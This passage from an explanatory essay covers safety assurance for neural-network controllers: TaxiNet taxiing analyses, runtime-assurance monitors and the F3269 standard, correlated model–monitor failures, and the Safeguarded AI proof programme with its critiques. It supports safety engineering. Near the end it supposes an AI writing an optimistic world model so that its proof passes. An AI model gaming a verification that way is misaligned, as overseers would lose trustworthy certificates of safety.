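where p is the estimated cross-track error in metres and θ the estimated heading error in degrees. The controller brings the estimated error to zero, not the true one. If the estimate is always 2 metres off, the aircraft settles 2 metres from the centreline and breaks Boeing's requirement. A constant error of 3 degrees in the heading estimate has nearly the same effect, because 0.44 × 3 / 0.74 is about 1.8 metres. A single bad image does little harm, since the next one arrives a fraction of a second later. The average error per image is therefore a poor guide to whether the aircraft stays on the runway.

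Several groups have analysed the whole loop of camera, network, controller and aircraft. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) calculates the starting positions from which TaxiNet steers the aircraft off the runway. The network did particularly badly near the runway's edges. Its performance also differed between the two sides, because the wing camera has a wider view of the runway when the aircraft starts left of the centreline. In one simulated run, the aircraft left the runway because of a painted marking. When the researchers covered the marking with a patch, the aircraft taxied correctly.

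*SAVER* tests the effect of random noise in the images. The aircraft starts 5 metres from the centreline, at a 10-degree angle to it, and should be within 1 metre of the line after taxiing 100 metres. With noisy images, the probability of achieving this was below 90%.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead models the loop as a Markov chain, in which each situation leads to the next with a certain probability. Building this model requires knowing how often the network is wrong in each situation. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) lets the network's estimates take any value and works out which values the rest of the system can tolerate, so it doesn't need those error rates. The result is a condition on the estimates rather than a probability, which is closer to what the designer of a safeguard needs.

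### Four monitors and a command to stop

Engineers at Collins Aerospace built a safeguard around the network instead of trying to certify it. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes four monitors.

| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Calculates the cross-track error by adding up GPS velocity over time | Preferred source |
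| Computer vision | Finds the centreline in the image with conventional edge and pattern detection | If GPS is unavailable or less accurate; also resets the GPS position |
| Inertial | Calculates the cross-track error from measured accelerations | If neither of the others is available |
| Confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | To help decide when to resume normal taxiing |

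A selector continually picks the position monitor with the highest confidence. A second program, the contingency manager, then gives one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. It chooses the command based on the aircraft's current distance from the centreline and where the aircraft would stop if it braked. The engineers generated both programs from formal specifications, with a proof that the programs satisfy them.

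The slow command gives the network time to improve its estimate and reduces the room the aircraft needs to stop. Suppose the aircraft is moving at 5 metres per second, 10 degrees away from the line. Detection takes half a second, and the brakes then slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second every second. It rolls 8.75 metres before it stops and drifts about 1.5 metres sideways. At half the speed, it rolls 2.8 metres and drifts about half a metre.

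For the demonstration, the engineers deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and used it to taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon images and used it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that the mechanism can work against one plausible defect, but Cofer reports no failure rates, so the demonstration cannot provide one for a hazard analysis.

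*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) adds a failure detector to TaxiNet and tries two fallbacks. One steers by GPS with the same formula. The other slows the aircraft a little each time the detector finds a failure, until the detector accepts a camera image. The set of starting positions that led to failure shrank noticeably but did not disappear. The extra computation slowed the system from 33 to 25 cycles a second, so at 5 metres a second the aircraft travels 20 centimetres per cycle instead of 15.

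### What the standard asks for

The Collins engineers followed a 2017 standard, F3269, from the standards body ASTM. ASTM lists F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), as the active version. Shield AI (2025) described a safeguard for its military autonomy software that has several monitors and is designed to comply with F3269-21.

The standard calls this approach runtime assurance. It applies to any "complex function" that has not gone through aviation's usual development assurance, such as a neural network. A safety monitor watches the function or the aircraft, and a switch hands control to a recovery function if either crosses a threshold. The threshold lies inside the limits that the aircraft must never exceed, which leaves a margin for the recovery. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the "simplex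 architecture" of 1998, in which a simple, trusted controller protects a system run by a more capable one.

The standard defines where a safeguard counts by its coverage,

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M,

where D_M is the set of operating conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, and D_RF the set from which at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The designer must ensure that the system operates only where the two overlap. For TaxiNet, an aircraft half a metre from the runway's edge and heading outwards at full taxiing speed is outside D_RF, because braking comes too late even if the monitor works perfectly. An aircraft with no GPS signal and no visible centreline is outside D_M once its inertial estimate has drifted. That can happen quickly. If the measured acceleration is wrong by 0.01 metres per second squared, the position is off by half a metre after 10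 seconds and by 2 metres after 20.

Timely detection therefore depends on the whole chain, and ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. The safety of the fallback also depends on the surroundings. A stationary aircraft is harmless on an empty taxiway but not on a runway where another aircraft is about to land, so the Collins engineers also tried to minimise unnecessary stops.

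The safeguard must also be independent of the model. A recovery function may use only data that the system has checked, and the safeguard's components need the full level of development assurance. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if a failure of the neural network's function could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet level A, the strictest. But coverage is a yes-or-no property, so it does not give a probability that the safeguard will fail.

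### When failure rates can be multiplied

Suppose a model fails once in 100 uses and its monitor misses one failure in 100. It is tempting to multiply the two and claim one unhandled failure in 10,000. The correct formula is

P(unhandled failure) = P(model fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the model has failed).

The result is 10⁻⁴ only if the monitor is as reliable on the model's failures as on everything else. If it misses 30% of those failures, the result is 0.01 × 0.3 = 3×10⁻³, which is 30 times as high.

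Such a figure can arise even if the monitor's design has no fault. Suppose 1% of images show low sun on a wet runway, and the model and the monitor each fail on 55% of them. On all other images, each fails about 0.45% of the time. Both then have an average failure rate of about 1%, and their failures are independent within each group of images. But they fail together on about 3×10⁻³ of all images, almost entirely because of the low-sun images, which contribute 0.01 × 0.55².

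Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence*, gives the general formula for two channels A and B:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Here θ is the probability that a channel fails on a given input, or the input's difficulty for that channel. The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both channels. In the example, it is about 2.9×10⁻³ and accounts for nearly all of the risk. Rushby adds that engineers can rarely estimate the covariance well, and that the formula applies to a system and its monitor as much as to two versions of a program.

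The taxiing system has several such possible shared causes. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists invisible or obscured centreline markings among the events that could lead an aircraft off the side of the runway. Worn paint would affect both the network and the computer-vision monitor, and so would a dirty lens if they use the same camera. The GPS monitor depends indirectly on the camera, because it adds up velocities from a starting position that the computer-vision monitor resets. If the computer-vision monitor mistakes another painted line for the centreline, the GPS estimate will also be wrong. The inertial monitor starts from the better of those two estimates, so it can be wrong as well.

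Shared training data can make two networks fail together even when their sensors are separate. If engineers train a second network to recognise the first one's mistakes, and the training set for both contains no examples of a wet runway at night, neither network has learned about that situation. Both networks can also learn the same mistake from wrong labels.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, advise engineers not to assume independence and to base estimates of correlation on experiments where possible. An example in their later templates for safety cases (2021) shows how easy that assumption is to make. Two detectors with different cameras each find 85% of vehicles, and the resulting claim is that both miss a vehicle 2% of the time. That figure is 0.15 × 0.15, which assumes that the detectors fail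 independently. If both missed the same vehicles, the figure would be 15%. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues do ask for test results that demonstrate independence, and they warn that the figure depends on conditions such as the weather.

By the zero-failure rule, the monitor must detect about 300 of the model's own failures, without missing any, to show at 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them. A model that fails once in 100 uses produces about 300 failures in 30,000 uses, while one that fails once in 10,000 needs three million uses. A more reliable model therefore makes its monitor harder to test in ordinary operation. Engineers can provoke failures with altered images or a badly trained network, as in the taxiing demonstration, but the monitor may detect these more or less reliably than natural failures.

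### A second channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around the covariance for a special case. Channel A is complex and certainly contains faults, so engineers claim only a failure rate for it. Channel B is so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that it may contain no faults at all. For B, they estimate the probability that it is imperfect, not how often it fails. The bound is then

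P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

If B is perfect, it never fails, and if it is imperfect, at worst it fails every time A does. The probability that A fails can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect because B's perfection does not change from one input to the next, so a difficult input that makes A fail does not make B more likely to be imperfect. If the model fails once in 100 uses and the monitor's program has a 1% probability of containing a fault, the bound is 10⁻⁴, however the difficult inputs are distributed.

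This 10⁻⁴ combines a 99% chance that the monitor never fails with a 1% chance that it misses up to 100% of the model's failures, so it is not an ordinary failure rate. Like the failure allowance δ, the 1% applies to the whole fleet at once. If the monitor does fail, the rate of unhandled failures could be as high as 10⁻² across the fleet.

The people who make the two estimates can also get both wrong for the same reason, such as a misunderstanding of how the aircraft moves. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, three estimates are enough for a conservative bound that allows for this. The third can be the probability of a mistake that invalidates the other two. If it is one in 1,000, it adds about 10⁻³ to the 10⁻⁴ and so makes up most of the bound. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect"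 channel, which may have faults but would fail extremely rarely.

Such a second channel is conceivable for taxiing. A program that calculates a stopping point and compares it with a limit is much smaller than a network with two million parameters, and engineers can prove its properties. But even perfect software does not help if the GPS signal is wrong, so sensor failures need a separate analysis. Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for an aircraft's position, but the prospects are much worse for pedestrians, because a camera-based monitor would have to recognise pedestrians itself to notice that the network had missed one.

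### Measuring what a monitor is worth

Engineers often test a monitor by counting how many of the model's errors it detects. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that take the consequences into account. Let S be a score for the safety of what follows a prediction, and M a score for progress with the mission. Each measure is an average over the conditions in which the system operates:

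- safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)
- residual hazard = S(with a perfect model) − S(with monitor)
- availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored model. The safety gain can be negative, because a false alarm is sometimes dangerous.

The researchers tried the measures on an image classifier, a simulated car and a drone that has to choose an emergency landing site. For the car and the drone, they scored each prediction separately and then scored what happened to the whole system.

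| Experiment | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier errors, monitor with its own features | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 |
| Classifier errors, monitor using the classifier's features | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 |
| Car, errors per image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car, accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone, each possible landing site | 0.805 | 0.195 | not used |
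| Drone, landing site finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | not used |

In the car experiment, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in 53 simulated drives with smoke, sun flare, faulty pixels and other disturbances. The monitor detected about three quarters of the detector's errors on individual images and raised a false alarm on one image in fifteen. However, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. This was mostly because the first alarm stopped the simulated car for the rest of the drive, so even infrequent false alarms lost a lot of driving time. A real car could start again, but false alarms would still be a problem for TaxiNet. It runs 33 cycles a second, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per image would mean an alarm every three seconds.

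The drone's monitor rejected 80% of the unsafe landing sites but removed only a third of the hazard. Sometimes it rejected a good site when no other was available, so the drone had to open its parachute wherever it was.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

The classifier results are the most discouraging. The network sorted small photographs into ten categories, and the researchers changed the brightness of test images to imitate unfamiliar lighting. The monitors' detection and false-alarm rates can be calculated by dividing the figures in the table by the network's shares of wrong and right answers. The monitor that used the classifier's features flagged 23% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones, no better than raising alarms at random. The monitor that used its own features did only a little better, flagging 57% of the wrong answers and 45% of the right ones. Guerin and colleagues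 chose simple monitors to illustrate their measures, not to perform well, but the results show that a detector of unfamiliar images may reveal little about errors.

Part of the reason is that the network can misclassify familiar images and classify unfamiliar ones correctly. It was wrong on 21% of the unaltered test images and on 32% of the whole evaluation set. If that set contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, even a perfect detector of altered images would have missed a third of the network's errors. It would also have rejected correctly classified images amounting to 28% of the whole set.

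The difficulty persists with more recent networks. The street-scene system that Badjie and colleagues tested in 2026 controlled its errors less well after the data set changed, which is when such a monitor is most needed.

The confidence monitor has a suitably limited role in the taxiing architecture. It helps decide when the aircraft may resume normal taxiing after an intervention, while the position monitors decide when it should slow down or stop. If the confidence monitor wrongly accepts an unfamiliar image, the aircraft may speed up too early, but the position monitors can still make it slow down or stop.

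### A guarantee for the monitored model

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that a learned model never fails in an uncertain environment. They also doubt that any learned model for a real task could be "possibly perfect" in Littlewood and Rushby's sense. But they think a statistical guarantee is achievable for a model and its monitor together.

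Their monitor records the network's internal features for many known examples, groups similar ones and draws a box around each group. Positive boxes contain examples that the network got right, and negative boxes contain its mistakes. In operation, the monitor accepts a decision if its features fall in a positive box and rejects it if they fall in a negative one. The guarantee has two levels. For each box b, the probability of a wrong verdict on inputs that fall in the box is limited:

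P(error in b ≤ ε_b) > 1 − δ_b.

A similar bound applies to how often a future input will fall outside all the boxes that the monitor can judge with confidence. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two levels to future work.

The union bound is a simple way to combine the bounds for individual boxes. The error among accepted inputs is at most the largest ε_b, and the probability that this is false is at most the sum of all the δ_b. With 100 boxes, a tolerance of 0.01 and a total failure allowance of 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 61,000 fresh i.i.d. examples in every box, or 6.1 million altogether.

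Engineers who only want the average error of accepted decisions can treat the model and monitor as one system and count its errors on fresh data. This takes about 38,000 accepted examples for the same tolerance and failure allowance. The boxes justify the additional data only if someone needs a separate limit for each region, for example because an error has worse consequences in some regions than in others. Similarly, according to Bensalem and colleagues, an average error rate for the perception model is enough to analyze the whole system if the model's failures are unrelated to those of other components, but correlated failures require a statement about the particular input.

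### Does the model still need a bound?

One view is that a strong safeguard makes a bound on the model unnecessary. ASTM's example is the system that keeps American F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. It takes over when impact is imminent, whoever or whatever is in control. In a piloted aircraft the "unassured function" is the pilot, and nobody has to bound the pilot's error rate first. The standard is meant to let developers improve a complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, which would be much harder if every new version needed its own proof.

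This works if the safeguard's coverage is complete and its fallback is harmless, but neither is guaranteed for a taxiing aircraft. Littlewood and Rushby's formula bounds the system's probability of failure by multiplying the model's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If that probability is 1% and the model fails at most once in 100 uses, the bound is 10⁻⁴. If engineers claim nothing about the model, they must assume that it always fails, and the bound rises to 10⁻².

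Even if the monitor never misses a failure, stopping the aircraft carries some risk. Suppose one unplanned stop in 1,000 leads to a dangerous conflict with other traffic. If the network causes a stop in 1% of taxi operations, the risk is 10⁻⁵ per operation. At 20%, it is 2×10⁻⁴. ASTM advises designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for a well-designed complex function, and to specify an acceptable rate of false alarms.

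The second view is therefore stronger, but it requires only a modest bound. The relevant measure is how often the safeguard has to act, not the network's average error per image. Engineers can count these interventions directly, treating each taxi operation as one trial. If about 300 independent operations pass without an intervention, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the intervention rate is below 1%. They need separate counts for low sun, rain and worn markings if these are common at the airport. They also need a new count after retraining the network, even if the safeguard has not changed.

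## The Safeguarded AI programme: bounds proved against a model of the world

Engineers could describe the aircraft and the airport in equations, and prove for each new version of the taxiing network that the aircraft stays within its limits. They would not have to count interventions again after every change to the network. The bound would depend on the proof and on how well the equations match reality.

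*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for AI in general, from self-driving cars to systems more capable than people. It argues that testing alone can't justify high confidence, because the assumptions behind the tests may stop holding. The paper concludes that a car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver probably fails less than once in a million miles. By the zero-failure rule, the confidence in that claim is only 63%. Even that confidence no longer holds if, in the paper's example, other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars.

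### A model, a specification and a verifier

Their proposal has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of what happens after the AI acts. For a power grid, it would include equations for how frequency and voltage respond when a battery discharges or a power station fails. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) gives the examples of a voltage that must never fall below a set level and a minimum number of minutes of backup power. The verifier produces a proof, called a certificate, that the AI meets the specification in the model. A separate and much simpler program can check the proof.

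With a world model, a proof can cover the consequences of a network's outputs, as in the analyses of whole encounters between aircraft.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from level 0, where assumptions about the world are only implicit in the data, to level 4, where the model is derived from the laws of physics. At level 5, the specifications hold in every possible world. A test-set bound has no explicit world model, so it is at level 0 however tight it is. Verifiers range from no guarantee (level 0) through ad hoc tests (level 1) to a proven limit on the probability of failure (level 9) and a proof short enough for people to read (level 10).

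### Keeping a grid near 50 hertz

A much simplified power grid shows how the parts fit together. Let x be the deviation of the grid's frequency from 50 Hz. Each second, a battery makes a correction u, and a disturbance w, such as a factory switching on, pushes the frequency up or down:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ.

This equation is the world model, together with the assumption that w is never larger than 0.1 Hz in either direction. The specification is that the deviation never exceeds 0.5 Hz. A neural network chooses u, and its designers trained it to halve the deviation every second. Suppose a verification tool proves that its correction is never more than 0.05 Hz off, for any deviation up to 0.5 Hz. If the deviation is now at most 0.3 Hz, then a second later

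|xₜ₊₁| ≤ 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.3.

A deviation that starts within 0.3 Hz therefore stays within 0.3 Hz as long as the model holds. This range is called a forward-invariant set. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) looks for forward-invariant sets for existing controllers, such as one that a manufacturer submits to a regulator.

If the disturbance limit is d, the smallest range that the proof can guarantee is 2(0.05 + d). At d = 0.2 Hz, this is 0.5 Hz, which is the whole safe range, and the proof fails for any larger limit.

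### From the proof to a probability of harm

Real disturbances have no hard limit, because two power stations can fail in the same second. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this by giving the model a probability of being wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system that is proved safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million per second, the probability of harm is at most 0.36% over an hour and 8.3% over a day. These bounds are pessimistic because the example grid would still be within its limit after a single disturbance of up to 0.3 Hz.

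By the zero-failure rule, 35 days of records without a disturbance above 0.1 Hz would support an ε of one in a million per second, if every second were independent. Storms and failures cluster, so the records would have to be much longer. Dalrymple mentions that nuclear plants often need systems with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year. Meeting that requirement would take an ε of about 3×10⁻¹². Supporting that value would take 30,000 years of records, as long as testing the whole system directly.

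The model has one large advantage over direct testing, because grid records from before the AI was installed count as evidence for it. Those records remain valid when engineers retrain the network, so the retrained network needs only a new proof. The exception is an AI that changes its own surroundings, as when thousands of batteries run the same network and all react at once.

Engineers can also build random disturbances into the model. The proof then uses a score that is never negative and is at least 1 in every harmful state. Suppose the controller keeps the expected score after the next step no higher than the present score. If the score starts at 0.001, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most 0.001, since otherwise its average would have risen. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale. If the expected score may rise by c in each step, the bound over n steps becomes

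P(harm in the model) ≤ V₀ + cn,

where V₀ is the starting score. With V₀ = 10⁻⁶ and c = 10⁻⁹, the bound for an hour of one-second steps is 4.6×10⁻⁶.

The probability of harm in the real world is at most this figure plus the probability that the model is wrong. If the probability that the model is wrong is still 0.36% an hour, it is almost 800 times as large as the figure from the proof, so a better proof would hardly change the total.

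### What ARIA has funded and changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, has run a programme based on these ideas since 2024. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The plan was to use powerful general AI to design narrow controllers for power grids, clinical trials or telephone networks. A controller would enter service only after a "gatekeeper" had checked its certificate, and operators would keep monitoring whether conditions still matched the model.

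| Part of the programme | Original plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Mathematical languages for models, specifications and certificates | 22 projects |
| Software tools | £14.2 million | Wider scope, with money from the machine-learning part |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit organisation | Cancelled |
| Physical systems | £5.4 million, then a further £8.4 million | Nine first-phase teams; second phase cancelled |
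| Cybersecurity | Not a separate part | Eight projects, £22 million |

The figures for the original plan come from ARIA (2024), Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of funded projects. One of the 22 theory projects, at the University of Birmingham, works on supermartingale certificates.

ARIA stopped the machine-learning part in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he expected general models to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. The agency later dropped the second phase for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, gives the further reason that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

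The programme has not yet produced the demonstration it was set up for. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still describes demonstrations in critical systems as future work and gives no proven failure rate for any physical system. It does report preparatory work on drug supply chains, where a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project, which ran until May 2026, aimed to develop test problems and software for coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, but its page lists no results.

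Verification research on power grids still appears far from the scale of the Oxford project, which was preparing for millions of devices on the British grid. *Power System CBFs* (2026) describes earlier work that verified a standard test network with 30 nodes, including its voltage limits, without simplifying the model. None of the verification work it reviews included a real-time safety filter in the control loop.

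The move to cybersecurity is sensible because people design software and processors and can in principle describe their behaviour completely. It also postpones the harder question of whether anyone can validate a model of a physical system well enough. Ammann still hopes to reach energy and transport as the tools mature, but the programme ends in late 2027.

### Incomplete models

The best-known critique is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, nobody could collect accurate enough data on the starting conditions. At best, he expects guarantees about "rough approximations of such behavior, over short periods of time".

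Steve Omohundro, who worked on the 2024 proposal, argued in the discussion under Dickson's post that physicists do have a complete theory of the forces that matter in everyday life, and that engineers derive reliable models from it. His best example is bridges. Engineers know the rules for building them and the conditions in which the rules apply, so a computer could prove that a new design follows the rules. Another participant objected that engineers don't derive their rules from fundamental physics, but use different approximations for each problem, fill the gaps with measurements and overbuild to cover the rest.

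The history of bridges supports the objection. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, compared with less than 0.4% per decade later. A proof in 1875 that a bridge followed the rules of the day would have given little assurance that it would stand, because engineers still needed a better theory on which to base those rules.

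The grid proof has no time limit, so Dickson is wrong about "short periods" as far as the proof itself is concerned. Omohundro makes the same point about a weight on a spring, whose energy limits its movement for ever. But if the model has even a small chance of being wrong at each step, the guarantee weakens with time, as Dickson expects.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. For instance, it can allow for any human behaviour within a broad set rather than predict what a person will do, and the verifier must then prove safety for every behaviour in the set. This is the proponents' best answer, but safety is harder to guarantee over a broader set. In the grid example, doubling the disturbance limit uses up the entire safety margin, and going further requires a better controller or a larger battery. Dalrymple wants AI to reduce the reserves that British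 grid operators now keep as a precaution, which contribute to balancing costs of over £3 billion a year. A very cautious model would bring some of those reserves back.

They also reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true and useful, since a regulator can challenge a written limit of 0.1 Hz. They argue less convincingly that if an AI can plan well enough to be dangerous, an accurate model of the world must be possible. A harmful plan has to work only once, so an AI could make one without a model that covers every case, as a safety model must.

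### Harm that is hard to define

A specification can also leave out something important. A controller could keep the voltage within its limits by disconnecting a city, so the specification has to require it to maintain the power supply too. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a substitute measure for harm may work well until a capable system optimises for it.

One participant in the discussion of Dickson's post argues that programmers can prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. The participant says they can't prove that its ordinary messages will never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's server, because the proof would have to describe every system the program might affect. In reply, Omohundro proposes a narrower goal, in which each piece of infrastructure is provably secure against a defined class of attacks and rejects any request that comes without a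 proof that the request follows the rules.

Biology is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens to be a relatively easy target, which is plausible for a fixed list of known sequences. They also propose an AI that would verify whether any given sequence could be used to cause harm. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals that depend on a model capable of this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

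Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical, partly because even simple forms of self-verification are NP-complete. But NP-complete problems can still be solvable in practice. Verifying neural networks is also NP-complete, yet current tools settle all the standard queries about the collision-avoidance networks.

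### What cheap proofs change

Until recently, the work needed to write proofs was reason enough to doubt the whole approach. ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), reports that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or fewer than 350 lines per person per year.

AI has removed much of this obstacle. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, in which general language models received 12,504 formal specifications and had to write programs and prove them correct. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Newer models are considerably better. In 2024 Omohundro cited forecasts that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and it has since passed that level.

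Nobody has to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check each step and reject a false proof. If a new proof takes hours instead of years, engineers can require one for every update.

None of this makes the disturbance limit of 0.1 Hz more accurate. Ammann writes that as verification grows, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. AI can help people examine these, for example by finding cases where two versions of a specification differ. But a person who knows the grid still has to judge whether those cases matter, and measurements have to confirm the limit.

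Making proofs easy to produce also creates a new risk. If the same AI writes both the world model and the proof, the easiest way to obtain a certificate is to write an optimistic model. For example, reducing the disturbance limit to 0.01 Hz would make the grid proof much easier but the guarantee worthless. Engineers should therefore set the limits from measurements before anyone looks for a proof, just as a separate team keeps the test images away from a network's developers.

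ARIA's cybersecurity projects combine proofs with testing for similar reasons. The call acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, that real attacks may not be among those assumed, and that the underlying hardware and software may not behave as assumed. In each eight-week cycle, the developers spend six weeks building and verifying a component, and then an independent team spends a week trying to break it.

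If a system relies on cameras, the world model also has to describe what the cameras will record, and no equation specifies how a pedestrian looks in low sun. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can still define safety for the whole car, even if they can't define correct object detection. A proof that the car rarely hits anyone would need a limit on how often the detector misses a pedestrian. That limit would have to come from a test-set bound, so the proof would be valid only in the conditions the test images represent.
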